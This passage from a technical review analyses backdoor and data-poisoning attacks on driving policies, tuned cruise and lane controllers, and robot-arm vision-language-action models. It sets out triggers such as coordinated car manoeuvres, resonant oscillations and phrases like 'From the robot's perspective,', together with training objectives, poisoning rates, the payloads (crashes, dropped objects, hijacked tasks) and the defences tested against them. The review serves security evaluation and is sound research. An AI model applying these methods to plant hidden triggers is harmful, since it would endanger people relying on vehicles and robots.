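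Those collision rates are also a poor guide to ordinary roads, because Xu, Ding and colleagues kept only scenarios that made at least two of their four models crash. When an unpoisoned model already crashes in 60% to 83% of runs, there is little room for a backdoor to raise the rate.

The table shows how six payloads would affect two common results, and which measure would show each payload's harm more directly. It assumes the Bench2Drive protocol and a car that otherwise drives well.

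| Payload | Collision rate | Driving score | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard on a clear road, then drives on | No change unless another car hits it | No change if it finishes | Unwarranted braking |
| Stops for good | No change unless another car hits it | Falls to the share of the route completed | Time stationary on a clear road |
| Accelerates into the car ahead | Rises | Multiplied by 0.60 at any speed | Impact speed |
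| Brakes late but just in time | No change | No change | Lowest time to collision |
| Swerves out of its lane and back, hitting nothing | No change | Little or no change | Largest lane departure and how long it lasts |
| Drives safely to the attacker's destination | No change | Falls, as if the car had stopped | Route deviation and end point |

To measure unwarranted braking, a researcher needs a rule for when braking is justified. One possible rule counts braking as unwarranted when the car decelerates at more than 4 m/s² although the light is green and nothing is within five seconds of its path. The researcher can check how often the rule is wrong by running the clean model on the same stretch of road with the trigger present.

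Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 m behind a stopped van, approaching at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of two seconds. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) uses this measure for a non-backdoor attack on cars that share sensor data. In 4 of 10 CARLA runs, the attacked car detected a stopped vehicle late, and its time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst case it had 0.1 seconds left at 22 km/h, a gap of about 60 cm, which is too short to stop in. A collision rate would not reflect the delay in any run where the car still stopped in time.

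Averaging deviation over a whole drive can hide a short lane departure. Being 2 m out of position for two seconds of a 100-second drive raises a car's mean deviation by only 4 cm. In one of Sahu and colleagues' tests, blurring every fourth frame reduced Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 18, even though its mean distance from the lane centre fell from 0.23 m to 0.13 m.

The last row of the table matters for attacks like the one by Sun and colleagues, who steered cars to a destination of their choice. A low driving score would show that the car didn't complete its route, but not that it had taken its passenger where the attacker chose.

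### What a backdoor study should report

As of October 2026, no published backdoor study seems to use Bench2Drive or NAVSIM, though a recent one could be easy to miss. The 2026 attacks by Shuai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, for example, used nuScenes. Sun and colleagues cite a driving model from Bench2Drive's collection, but they attacked unpoisoned models.

A study using these tests would need to run the four-condition test, include near-triggers, and repeat its runs. If the 5-point variation in Bench2Drive scores is a standard deviation, one run per condition gives a 95% interval of about ±20 points for the backdoor's added effect. Ten runs per condition narrow the interval to about ±6 points.

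Two models trained on the same poisoned data can differ, so repeating the drive with one model isn't enough. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained their model three times and tested each version with three random seeds, the numbers that set the random details of a run. They reported a Bench2Drive driving score of 92.4, with a standard deviation of 1.7 between trained versions. *When the World Lies* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that predict the results of a robot's actions, reports averages over several seeds, with 50 episodes for each.

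Bench2Drive has only five routes for each traffic situation, so results for a single situation need special care. If a triggered car doesn't hit a pedestrian on any of the five, its true collision rate could still be as high as 52%.

The study should name the protocol and controller, and test swerving payloads with the steering override switched off. It should also publish a log of each run that records positions, speeds, headings and when the trigger was in view. Other researchers could then calculate impact speeds or lane departures without repeating the simulation. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recalculated comfort from such logs, but they first had to rerun all eight models because none of the published results included the logs.

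## Backdoor experiments in driving simulators

Three studies have used driving simulators to test backdoors triggered mainly by motion, such as another car changing lanes or repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

### One car's manoeuvre as the trigger

The earliest of the three, *Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022), used reinforcement learning to train a policy to drive a simulated car in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The policy received the exact positions, speeds and headings of its own car and up to six vehicles ahead. It chose among five commands, such as "speed up" and "turn left", and ordinary control software carried them out.

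The trigger is a short sequence of movements by one nearby car. In one version, the attacker's car moves into the victim's lane, holds its speed briefly, then moves back and slows down. The attacker runs the victim's training and, for a limited time after the trigger, changes the reward so that the policy earns it for getting close to the vehicle ahead and for crashing. The policy therefore learns its own way to crash instead of copying a fixed action.

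Yu and Liu tested attacks on a motorway, on a two-way road where the car overtakes in the oncoming lane, and at a roundabout. They counted an attack as successful if the car crashed within a set time after the trigger. The last column shows results for a second driving model, which they poisoned in the same way but which had no memory of earlier moments.

| Scenario | Clean car, no trigger | Poisoned car, no trigger | Poisoned car, trigger | Poisoned car without memory, trigger |
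|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, first trigger | 4% | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Motorway, second trigger | 4% | 2% | 100% | 5% |
| Two-way road | 4% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 20% | 24% | 98.5% | 31% |

On average, the crashes came between 1.8 and 4.4 seconds after the trigger. The untriggered rates cover runs of up to 40 seconds, so the real difference between triggered and untriggered runs is larger than the table suggests.

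Yu and Liu don't report how a clean car responds to the trigger, which the four-condition test also requires. A car that cuts in and then slows down might cause some crashes even when the model being tested has no backdoor. The model without memory is a partial substitute, because it mostly failed to learn the backdoor but still faced the same manoeuvres. Outside the roundabout, it crashed in at most 5% of triggered cases, so the manoeuvre alone probably wasn't very dangerous there. In the roundabout, it crashed in 31% of triggered cases, but also in 36% of runs without the trigger.

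Yu and Liu also tried two methods for detecting poisoned samples from a model's internal representations. Neither could separate the 494 poisoned samples from the other 23,506.

### Coordinated cars and temporal logic

The trigger that Chen and colleagues used in 2025 needs two coordinated cars. They specified it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. For example, a specification for two cars passing the victim together might read: "At some moment between the third and fourth second, car A is in a small area ahead of the victim in the left lane, and at some moment in the same second, car B is in the matching area in the right lane." In symbols, this is

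$$\Phi=\mathbf{F}_{[3,4]}\,(A\in R_{\text{left}})\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[3,4]}\,(B\in R_{\text{right}})$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in this interval" and $\wedge$ means "and". The interval has to be short. If it lasted ten seconds, car A could pass at the start and car B at the end, and the specification would still be true.

Software scores each simulated manoeuvre. The score is positive if the manoeuvre satisfies the specification, and otherwise more negative the further the cars are from satisfying it. Rule-based drivers control the two cars, so their movements look natural. The software varies the cars' starting positions and speeds until the score is positive. The same score later helps to select near-triggers.

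Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive on three maps of increasing difficulty. They poisoned 10% of the training data and added an equal number of near-trigger recordings, in which the victim responds correctly. The payload was a sudden left turn. They ran each test 100 times and recorded the mission violation rate, the share of runs in which the car failed to reach its destination.

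| Map | Trigger | Clean car, no trigger | Poisoned car, no trigger | Poisoned car, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Two cars pass together | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | One passes, one overtakes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | One brakes, one overtakes | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Medium | Two cars pass together | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Medium | One passes, one overtakes | 23% | 21% | 89% |
| Medium | One brakes, one overtakes | 23% | 34% | 73% |
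| Hard | Two cars pass together | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| Hard | One passes, one overtakes | 18% | 29% | 100% |
| Hard | One brakes, one overtakes | 18% | 21% | 56% |

The trigger has a clear effect in every row. Even in the last, it raised the poisoned car's failure rate by 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 48. But none of the reported tests exposed the clean car to the trigger, so it isn't possible to subtract the effect of the manoeuvre itself.

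Comparisons between the medium and hard maps are less reliable. In one of the study's tables, the clean car's average reward is 319 on the medium map and 267 on the hard one, but in another table these figures are swapped. The results on these two maps for one passing car with a braking payload also match those for two passing cars with a left-turn payload to the second decimal place.

The table covers one training algorithm, COptiDICE. The attack was weaker on a car trained by plain imitation. On the hard map, that car failed in 35% of runs without the trigger and 31% with it, so the backdoor had no visible effect on whether the car arrived. Chen and colleagues still describe the attack as successful on all three algorithms they compared.

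### Training on near-triggers

The added near-triggers greatly reduced false activation. When the surrounding cars did something similar to the trigger, the poisoned cars failed in 78% to 100% of runs without the near-triggers, compared with 0% to 13% in the reported cases with them. The backdoor still worked when the real trigger appeared.

These results also partly make up for the lack of a clean-car test. If nearby manoeuvres alone made a car fail, the near-triggers should also have caused many failures. However, the poisoned car was trained on near-triggers, so a clean car might handle them worse.

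The low false activation rates probably understate how often the backdoor would activate by accident. Chen and colleagues created the test scenes from the same car positions and speeds that had produced the near-triggers used in training, so the tests don't show how the car would respond to unfamiliar near-triggers. They also used only near-trigger manoeuvres that scored −15 or lower, so those most like the trigger, with scores between −15 and 0, were missing from both training and testing.

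Chen and colleagues intended the backdoor to activate when two cars passed at 60 mph, but it activated at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, and further training on situations close to the trigger didn't narrow the range. This is possibly because the car's input contains current readings but no record of where other cars were a moment earlier, so the car may have learned to respond to an arrangement of cars rather than a manoeuvre. In the 2022 experiments, the trigger depended on the order of events, and the model without memory mostly failed to learn it.

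To estimate how often the triggers occur naturally, Chen and colleagues searched recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Two cars passed a third one together in 0.13% of all passes. At that rate, a car that other vehicles pass 100 times a day would encounter this trigger about once every eight days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter it about 130 times a day. The activation rate could be higher if two cars only have to be in the right positions, without having just passed.

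### What the scores measure

Chen and colleagues also report average displacement error (ADE), measured here against a clean car's path. For two cars passing together on the easy map, ADE rose from 1.5 m without the trigger to 107 m with it. A left turn off the road moves a car only a few metres sideways, so most of that distance must come from the clean car driving on after the attacked one has stopped.

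If one car stops immediately and another drives straight on at speed $v$ for a time $T$, the average distance between them, or average displacement error (ADE), is $vT/2$. At 10 m/s, the ADE reaches 107 m after about 21 seconds. Comparing the cars for twice as long would double it to 214 m, even though the crash is the same.

A harmless stop can therefore score as badly as a collision on average displacement error (ADE). When one car braked and another overtook on the easy map, the braking payload gave an ADE of 97 m, compared with 76 m for the left turn. On the hard map, the trigger raised the imitation-trained car's ADE from 1.7 m to 20 m, although the car reached its destination slightly more often.

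The mission violation rate is easier to interpret, but it counts harmless stops as well as crashes. With the braking payload, a 100% violation rate could mean that every car crashed or that every car stopped harmlessly. Chen and colleagues mention cars turning left into the roadside, but don't report collision rates or impact speeds.

The simulator gave the attacked model the car's speed and heading, directions to the next points on its route, and distances to surrounding objects up to 50 m away. The model processed no camera images, although the paper calls it end-to-end. A real car would first have to detect the two cars that form the trigger, including while they were behind or beside it. The experiment shows that a driving policy can learn to respond to two cars when it receives accurate information about them, but not that a camera-based model would recognise the same trigger.

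### Defending the driving policy

Chen and colleagues tested two defences applied during training, using the trigger in which two cars pass together. Smoothing averages each recorded action with those just before and after it, which weakens a sudden payload. DP-SGD limits unusually large updates to the model and adds random noise, so a few poisoned samples should have less influence.

| Map | Payload | No defence | Smoothing | DP-SGD |
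|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy | Braking | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Medium | Left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | Braking | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Hard | Left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | Braking | 100% | 31% | 100% |

The figures are mission violation rates with the trigger present. DP-SGD prevented no failures. Chen and colleagues think this is because the poisoned samples don't produce unusually large updates.

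Smoothing worked well against braking but not against turning. Chen and colleagues suggest that a turn is harder to smooth away because it combines steering and speed. Another possible reason is that a weakened left turn can still take a car off the road, while weakened braking may only slow it down.

Smoothing could also weaken legitimate emergency braking, because sudden braking in a recording looks much the same whether an attacker added it or a child ran into the road. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the cars drove with smoothing when the trigger was absent, so the defence's effect on normal driving is unknown.

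### A rhythm that the controller amplifies

The attack in *BADControl*, published in 2026, poisons the driving logs that engineers use to tune a conventional controller. Burbano and colleagues tested two common types. A PID controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how quickly the error is changing. An LQR controller combines several measurements, such as the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed.

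The attack uses resonance, the effect that makes a swing go higher when someone pushes it at the right moments. For example, suppose a car on cruise control is supposed to stay 15 m behind another car. The front car alternately speeds up and slows down, moving up to 4 m ahead of and behind where it would be at a steady speed. If the controller has a gain of 1 at this rhythm, the gap also varies by 4 m each way, and the cars stay well apart. If the gain is 5, the gap would vary by 20 m each way, so the cars collide. At a faster or slower rhythm, the same controller might keep a safe distance.

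The attacker tries to make the largest gain at any rhythm as high as possible:

$$\lVert G\rVert_\infty=\max_{\omega}\,|G(\omega)|$$

Here $|G(\omega)|$ is the gain for an oscillation of frequency $\omega$. To keep the attack hidden, Burbano and colleagues limit how many data points change and by how much. They also require the controller to remain stable, so that an oscillation dies away once nothing is driving it.

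An attack can work with very small changes to the data. When researchers altered 10% of the data for one lane-keeping controller by at most 0.1% of the largest recorded value, the peak gain rose from 1 to 2.5.

The poisoned controller responds to every rhythm, but much more strongly to one. It has no separate rule for detecting a trigger, so it fits the usual definition of a backdoor only loosely. The attacker doesn't have to match the rhythm perfectly. When Burbano and colleagues added moderate random variations to the attacker's acceleration, the number of crashes didn't change, and larger variations reduced it to about 60% of the original number. They didn't test whether ordinary stop-and-go traffic could also set off the backdoor.

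### Crashes and lane departures

In the cruise-control tests in CARLA, the victim followed an ordinary car, which followed the attacker. When the attacker's speed oscillated, the middle car copied it and passed the oscillation back to the victim. This let the attacker make the victim hit the middle car without being involved in the crash.

| Attacker's maximum acceleration | Clean controllers | Poisoned PID | Poisoned LQR |
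|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 0% | 33% | 78% |
| 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% | 100% | 100% |

These are crash rates, and here the clean controllers did face the trigger manoeuvres.

The 100% rate required a manoeuvre that other drivers would notice, although they might only think that someone was driving badly. In one example, each cycle of the trigger rhythm took about 11 seconds. At that rhythm, a smooth oscillation with a peak acceleration of 5 m/s² moves a car's speed about 33 km/h above and below its average, so a car averaging 72 km/h would keep swinging between about 39 and 105 km/h.

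The test cars also followed one another very closely, with set gaps of 15 and 20 m at speeds of 72 to 104 km/h, or between half a second and one second of travel. A longer gap would leave more room for the oscillation before the cars touched. The victim car had no separate crash-avoidance system, such as automatic emergency braking, and Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that additional protections could partly reduce the attack's effect.

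For one crash, they report that the victim was travelling 19.5 km/h faster than the car it hit. If two cars of equal weight stuck together after such an impact, each would change speed by about 10 km/h. Many drivers would escape serious injury, though a collision on a busy motorway can lead to more severe collisions. A crash rate of 100% is therefore a poor measure of injuries.

In the lane-keeping tests, the trigger was a regular error in the car's estimate of where the middle of the lane was. An attacker might cause this with patches placed along the road. The poisoned PID controller steered the car 62% into the next lane, compared with 0% for the clean one. The 62% isn't a crash rate or a share of runs. It is the share of the car's width that crossed the line:

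$$\text{encroachment}=\max\left(\frac{|e_{\max}|-e_b}{W},\,0\right)\times 100\%$$

Here $e_{\max}$ is the car's largest distance from the middle of the lane, $e_b=0.755$ m is the distance at which it touches the line, and $W=2.09$ m is its width. With the PID controller, the car crossed the line by about 1.3 m. With the poisoned LQR controller, it crossed by 0.9 m, or 43% of its width.

The clean controllers scored 0% partly because of how Burbano and colleagues set up the test. They chose the smallest oscillation that made the clean car touch the line, and touching the line counts as zero encroachment. If they had doubled the oscillation and the clean car had moved twice as far, it would have scored 36%. The cars' distances from the middle of the lane are more informative. The clean car reached 0.755 m and the poisoned PID car about 2.05 m, so the backdoor made the car swerve about 2.7 times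 as far.

### Small robot cars

Burbano and colleagues repeated the cruise-control attack in a laboratory with two small robot cars. The front car was the attacker, and the rear car measured its distance from it with a laser scanner. Both normally travelled at 1 m/s, with a set gap of 0.7 to 1.5 m.

When the attacker changed speed by up to 0.25 m/s, the poisoned robot crashed in 50% of tests. With changes of 0.5 or 0.75 m/s, it crashed every time. A robot with a clean controller never crashed, and Burbano and colleagues report no collisions without the trigger. They ran each attack three times. If this means three runs at each of the four gaps, there were 12 runs for each speed change, and the true crash rate could be as low as 74% even where all 12 runs ended in a crash.

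The experiment shows that the effect can still occur with real sensors, motors and delays. But it is a less demanding test of the attack's practicality than the motorway scenario, because the attacker drove directly in front of the victim and no middle car had to pass on the oscillation. A change of 0.5 m/s is also half the robots' normal speed.

### Defending the controller

The first defence, regularisation, penalises large settings while engineers tune the controller. Burbano and colleagues tried a range of penalties and report the lowest peak gain they found. The table converts their decibel figures into multiples.

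| Poisoned controller | Peak gain without defence | Peak gain with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation did not improve the controller with the highest gain. In LQR tuning, the penalty applies to an intermediate calculation, so the final controller can still have a sharp peak.

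The peak gain doesn't measure safety, either. The poisoned PID cruise controller had a gain of only 1.5, yet it crashed in every test with strong acceleration. Reducing the gain to 1.1 may prevent those crashes, but the table doesn't show whether it does. A very large penalty would also push a PID controller's settings towards zero, which would lower its gain but make it unsafe because it would ignore the car ahead.

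The second defence, for LQR controllers, assumes that the true data lie near the collected data. It searches for a controller that performs well on the collected data and keeps the peak gain below a chosen limit for every dataset within a set distance $\varepsilon$. There are infinitely many such datasets, so they can't be checked one by one. Burbano and colleagues use a result from control theory, the matrix S-lemma, to replace the separate gain limits for each dataset with a single condition that standard software can handle.

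This gives a guarantee, but only if the attacker changed no measurement by more than $\varepsilon$ and the mathematical model describes the car well enough. The defender has to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing what the attacker did. In the cruise-control example, the defence removed the peak and left the controller's response close to the clean controller's. Burbano and colleagues say the attacker couldn't cause a crash in several simulations, but they don't give a number.

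### Why an automated search missed the backdoor

A developer who doesn't know the trigger could still search for dangerous manoeuvres automatically. Song, Ozmen and colleagues built a tool for this, Acero, in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). It found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and 73.3% of these attacks caused a collision.

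Burbano and colleagues let Acero control the attacker's car and search for ways to make their poisoned cruise controllers crash. For each controller, they ran it 30 times, for a total of more than 15 hours. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. They don't report the same search on clean controllers, so the one crash may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

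Acero failed because it optimized only one step ahead. At each step, it chose the throttle and brake commands that most reduced the time to collision between the victim and the middle car. The backdoor attack first has to let the cars move apart so they swing back together harder. Suppose braking now would reduce the time to collision from six seconds to five, while accelerating would raise it to eight but lead to a crash ten seconds later. Acero would brake every time and never find the crash.

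The result is therefore evidence against one search strategy, not against simulation testing in general. A tool that planned several steps ahead, or looked for growing oscillations, might have succeeded. But the result also shows why a search that finds no crashes is weak evidence of safety. After 30 runs without a crash, a tester can be fairly confident that the same search would find one in less than about 12% of runs, but that figure doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who already knows the rhythm.

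Random traffic has a different weakness, which is that it may rarely or never produce the trigger. If a trigger occurs in 0.13% of passes, as two cars passing together did in the American recordings, a tester needs about 2,300 simulated passes for a 95% chance of seeing it once. That many passes are easy to simulate, but the estimate assumes that the artificial traffic behaves like the recorded traffic. A single failure would also be hard to notice on the hard map, where the same poisoned car failed in a third of runs without the trigger. A longer sequence may never appear, because choosing one of five commands at each of ten steps gives almost 10 million possible sequences.

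Near-trigger training makes the search even harder because most lookalikes no longer make the car fail, so testers have fewer clues.

The backdoor in *BADControl* is easier to find for someone who suspects it, because its trigger has only one main property to vary. A tester could make the car in front oscillate at 20 different frequencies, plot how strongly the victim responds to each, and look for a sharp peak. No comparable sweep could cover every possible roadside logo or every order in which nearby cars might change lanes.

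## Backdoor experiments with simulated robot arms

Most backdoor studies of robot arms use the same simulated tasks, a 2023 collection called LIBERO. Their results are still hard to compare because each study has its own rule for when an attack has succeeded. The same kind of behaviour can score close to 100% under one rule and close to 0% under another.

### What a LIBERO run records

LIBERO simulates an arm that handles household objects such as bowls, bottles and drawers. It has four widely used suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the layout of the objects changes from task to task; in LIBERO-Object, the object to pick up changes; and in LIBERO-Goal, the scene stays the same but the instruction changes. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks, such as putting two food cans in a basket.

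In each run, the model receives camera images and an instruction, then moves the arm. The run succeeds if the objects reach the required arrangement before time runs out, and fails otherwise. Researchers repeat each task and report the share of runs that succeed.

This score doesn't distinguish one failure from another. An arm that stops a centimetre short of the bowl scores zero, and so does one that sweeps the bowl off the table. Rough handling can also count as a success, because an arm that slams the bowl onto the plate has still completed the task. LIBERO's scenes contain no people, and the objects don't break.

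### Several actions from one set of images

Many newer models use action chunking, predicting several actions from one set of images and carrying them out before using new images. *SilentDrift* gives 10 to 100 actions as the typical chunk length. If an arm performs 20 actions a second, a chunk of 50 lasts 2.5 seconds.

Each action is a small movement from wherever the hand is now, so errors within a chunk add up:

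$$E=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions in the chunk and $\delta_i$ is the error in action $i$. An error of 1 mm in each of 50 actions leaves the hand 5 cm off target. A model that predicts one action at a time receives a new image after the first 1 mm error and can correct it.

A backdoored model might not correct the error, though, because a new image that still shows the trigger could make the model repeat it. Chunking removes chances to recover, but a backdoor can work without chunking.

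### Making the task fail

The simplest payload is failure of any kind. BadVLA, whose attacker trains the model for a customer, has no ordinary poisoning rate because it relies on two stages of training instead of a share of altered demonstrations. The first stage changes only the part of the model that processes images. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i\oplus\delta)-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

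where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's internal representation of the scene $x_i$, $f_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\delta$ is the trigger. The first term keeps ordinary scenes close to their original representations. The second, because of the minus sign, pushes triggered scenes away from ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

The second stage freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on clean data. The rest is never trained on representations of triggered scenes, so the model's actions become erratic when the trigger appears. In *BadVLA*, the similarity between triggered and untriggered representations fell from 0.98 to 0.21 after the first stage, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

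The attack success rate (ASR) on the OpenVLA model averaged 98.3% with a block of pixels as the trigger, 97.8% with a red mug and 96.1% with a red stick. The formula is

$$\text{ASR}=\min\!\left(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{poisoned, trigger}}}{S_{\text{clean, trigger}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{poisoned}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

where each $S$ is a task success rate. In 10 of the 12 combinations of trigger and suite, the poisoned model never completed a task with the trigger in view. The first factor is then 1, and the ASR depends only on how well the poisoned model works without the trigger. With the block on LIBERO-Goal, for example, the ASR is 96.6% although every triggered run failed, because the poisoned model completed 95.0% of its untriggered tasks and the clean model 98.3%. Most of the variation in these ASRs therefore has nothing to do with how strongly the trigger disrupts the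 arm.

In the same results, averaged over the suites, the red mug raised the clean model's failure rate from 2.5% to 5.0% and the poisoned model's from 3.3% to 98.8%. After subtracting the clean model's increase, the backdoor added about 93 percentage points.

Two of the study's other findings are less secure. The first is that both of the simpler attacks it tried for comparison left the robot with 0% task success, even without a trigger. But in *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues planted working backdoors in the same kind of model with ordinary poisoned demonstrations, so the failures probably reflect how the simpler attacks were trained more than whether they can work.

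Second, *BadVLA* reports that the backdoor survives further training. After fine-tuning on a different suite, the ASR ranged from 71.2% to 100%, averaging about 93%. Zhou and colleagues found a much lower ASR of 31.7% for the same attack, which they had planted using a larger set of 90 LIBERO tasks. Neither a customer nor a supplier can therefore be sure whether the backdoor will survive fine-tuning.

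### Opening the gripper

DropVLA has the narrower aim of making the gripper open at the wrong moment. It was first called TabVLA, a name Li and colleagues still use. In *DropVLA*, Xu (2025) concludes that an attacker can control individual safety-critical actions with very little poisoned data and no visible loss of ordinary performance. According to Failure First's summary of the paper, also titled *DropVLA*, the attack succeeded 98% to 99% of the time with as few as 0.31% of the training episodes poisoned, or about one in 320. Syeda and Elmahallawy found the attack much less reliable when they re-ran it on other data at a 2% poisoning rate.

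Action chunking makes this payload harder to learn. Consecutive chunks overlap, so the same moment appears in several training examples. If the gripper opens at that moment in one example and stays closed in another, the examples contradict each other. *TrapVLA* explains that DropVLA makes the examples agree within a short window.

In the DropVLA attack, Li and colleagues trained models to respond to a visual trigger alone, a word alone or both together, although the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes the attack as needing both. Averaged over three models, the attack's success rate was 88% with a red dot in the image, 95% with the word "carefully" and 93.5% with both.

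When a backdoor opens the gripper, the effect depends on timing. It makes no difference if the gripper is empty, but an object being carried will fall. If the arm has already lowered the object onto the table, the robot was about to open the gripper anyway.

### Drifting off target

SilentDrift adds a sideways movement that gradually grows as the robot's hand approaches an object, so the hand misses by a small distance and the failure looks like an ordinary error. The attacker poisons one demonstration per task, about 2% of all demonstrations, and doesn't need access to the model.

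The attack success rate (ASR) here is the relative drop in the poisoned model's own task success when the trigger is present. Averaged over the four suites, it was 93.2% for VLA-Adapter, a small model, and 92.7% for π0, a larger one. VLA-Adapter's average task success fell from 95.3% without the trigger to about 6% with it.

Several further tests help to explain the result:

- **Chunk size.** The ASR rose substantially when the model went from one action at a time to chunks of four, and then levelled off. This supports the idea that fewer new images mean fewer recoveries, although the theory alone would predict continued growth with longer chunks.
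- **Timing.** A trigger that appeared when the hand was 15 cm from the object worked about as well as one that was visible throughout. At 5 cm, the attack mostly failed because the hand had too little movement left.
- **Smoothness.** A constant sideways push caused about as many failures as the gradual one. The smooth start may help the attack to escape notice, but it isn't what makes the task fail.
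- **Poisoning rate.** At 1%, some tasks had no poisoned demonstration and the ASR dropped sharply. The model may therefore have learned the backdoor partly task by task, which would make it less useful against a robot whose tasks the attacker can't predict.

The attack also assumes that someone can track the hand's distance from the object and put a red dot in the camera image at the right moment. Leaving the dot visible throughout would avoid the timing problem but make the trigger easier to see.

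### Another object, or another task

GoBA (2025) is an attack meant to make the arm do something coherent that its user didn't ask for. *TMT*, a study mainly about detecting backdoors, re-ran the attack with a "toxic box" as the trigger. When told to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the triggered arm instead picked up the toxic box and carried it. *TMT* doesn't give a poisoning rate for this test or measure how often the arm completed the attacker's goal.

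It does report how often three poisoned models completed their original LIBERO-10 tasks:

| Attack | Payload | Task success without trigger | Task success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Any failure | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| GoBA | Picking up the toxic box | 95.0% | 0.4% |
| DropVLA | Opening the gripper | 94.0% | 0.0% |

All three attacks would have an attack success rate (ASR) between 99.6% and 100% under SilentDrift's formula. In the study's examples, one arm wanders away from its task, another picks up an object the user never mentioned, and the third repeatedly fails to hold anything. The formula was not designed to distinguish these behaviors, so a high score can't show that an attacker controls the robot.

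Li and colleagues' *AttackVLA* introduces an attack called BackdoorVLA and tests it more strictly. When a popcorn container and a trigger word appear together, the arm must reproduce the whole of a long action sequence taken at random from the same suite's demonstrations. The poisoning rate is 4%.

On OpenVLA, the attack succeeded in 100% of triggered runs on LIBERO-Object, 90% on LIBERO-Spatial and 92.2% on LIBERO-Goal, but only 19.2% on LIBERO-10. Li and colleagues think LIBERO-10 has too few demonstrations for its variety of tasks, so the poisoned demonstrations can't cover all the tasks. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased the LIBERO-10 figure to 49.4%, which fits their explanation. But on another model, π0-fast, the same increase halved the attack's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial, from 82.2% to 41.1%.

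How well the model performs ordinary tasks also limits this payload. On LIBERO-10, the poisoned SpatialVLA model completed 19% of its user's tasks without the trigger and 21% of the attacker's with it. Other factors matter too, since π0-fast completed 74% of ordinary LIBERO-Goal tasks but only 10% of the attacker's. Huang and colleagues later attempted whole-task payloads while poisoning only 1% of the demonstrations.

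A strict test can also understate danger. If the chosen sequence is to pick up a knife and put it in a drawer, a run where the arm drops the knife on the way counts as a failed attack.

### Choosing the failure with a phrase

TrapVLA plants four payloads in one model and gives each its own opening phrase. Starting an instruction with "From the robot's perspective," makes the gripper close too early. The other three phrases make it grasp in the wrong place, open too early, or release in the wrong place. The attacker chooses how far each action deviates from the correct point.

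For most of a poisoned demonstration, the robot behaves normally. In one example, only 23 actions differ from the clean version, although the phrase is present throughout. Ordinary training can therefore teach the model to ignore the phrase. TrapVLA addresses this by pairing each poisoned moment with its clean counterpart and training on the difference between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}}\big[\lVert \Delta a-\Delta\hat a\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}^c}\big[\max(\lVert \Delta\hat a\rVert_1-\epsilon,\,0)\big]$$

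Here $\Delta\hat a$ is the change the phrase makes to the model's action, and $\Delta a$ is the change the attacker wants. The first term covers the few moments $\mathcal{S}$ where the two demonstrations should differ. The second term covers all the others, $\mathcal{S}^c$, and penalises changes larger than a small tolerance $\epsilon$.

This attacker needs control over training and many poisoned samples, because each clean sample is paired with several poisoned ones. The claim does not include a low poisoning rate.

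An attack counts as successful if the gripper first opens or closes close enough to the chosen point:

$$\lVert d-\Delta\rVert_1<0.03$$

where $d$ is the gripper's actual offset from the object or destination and $\Delta$ is the chosen offset. If the units are metres, the errors in the three directions must add up to less than 3 cm. On OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, the success rates lay between 87.2% and 99.4%, with an average of 96.0% over the four suites and four failures.

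With ordinary poisoned training and the same phrases, the model usually grasped or released in the wrong place as intended, but it hardly ever opened the gripper early (0% to 1.7%). On another model, π0.5, ordinary poisoned training produced early opening in 95.8% to 100% of triggered runs, and TrapVLA's extra objective made little difference overall.

Simple poisoned demonstrations worked very well on π0.5, which is a flow-matching model. Such models, which also include π0, generate smooth movements instead of choosing each action from a fixed list. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues design a backdoor for flow-matching models and argue that attacks designed for models with fixed lists can't be applied to them directly. The π0.5 result suggests that this is true of some methods at most.

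TrapVLA scores an attack by where the gripper first opens or closes, regardless of whether the task fails. If an arm closes its gripper too early, opens it again and then picks up the cup normally, the attack counts as a success even though the robot completed its task.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Suppose a poisoned model completes 95% of its tasks without a trigger and 10% with it. SilentDrift's formula gives an ASR of (95 − 10)/95, or 89.5%, even if the arm never did anything the attacker chose. If the attacker wanted the arm to put a cup in a bin and it only flailed, a rule that counts only completed target tasks would give the same runs an ASR of 0%. TrapVLA's rule could give almost any figure, depending on where the gripper first closed.

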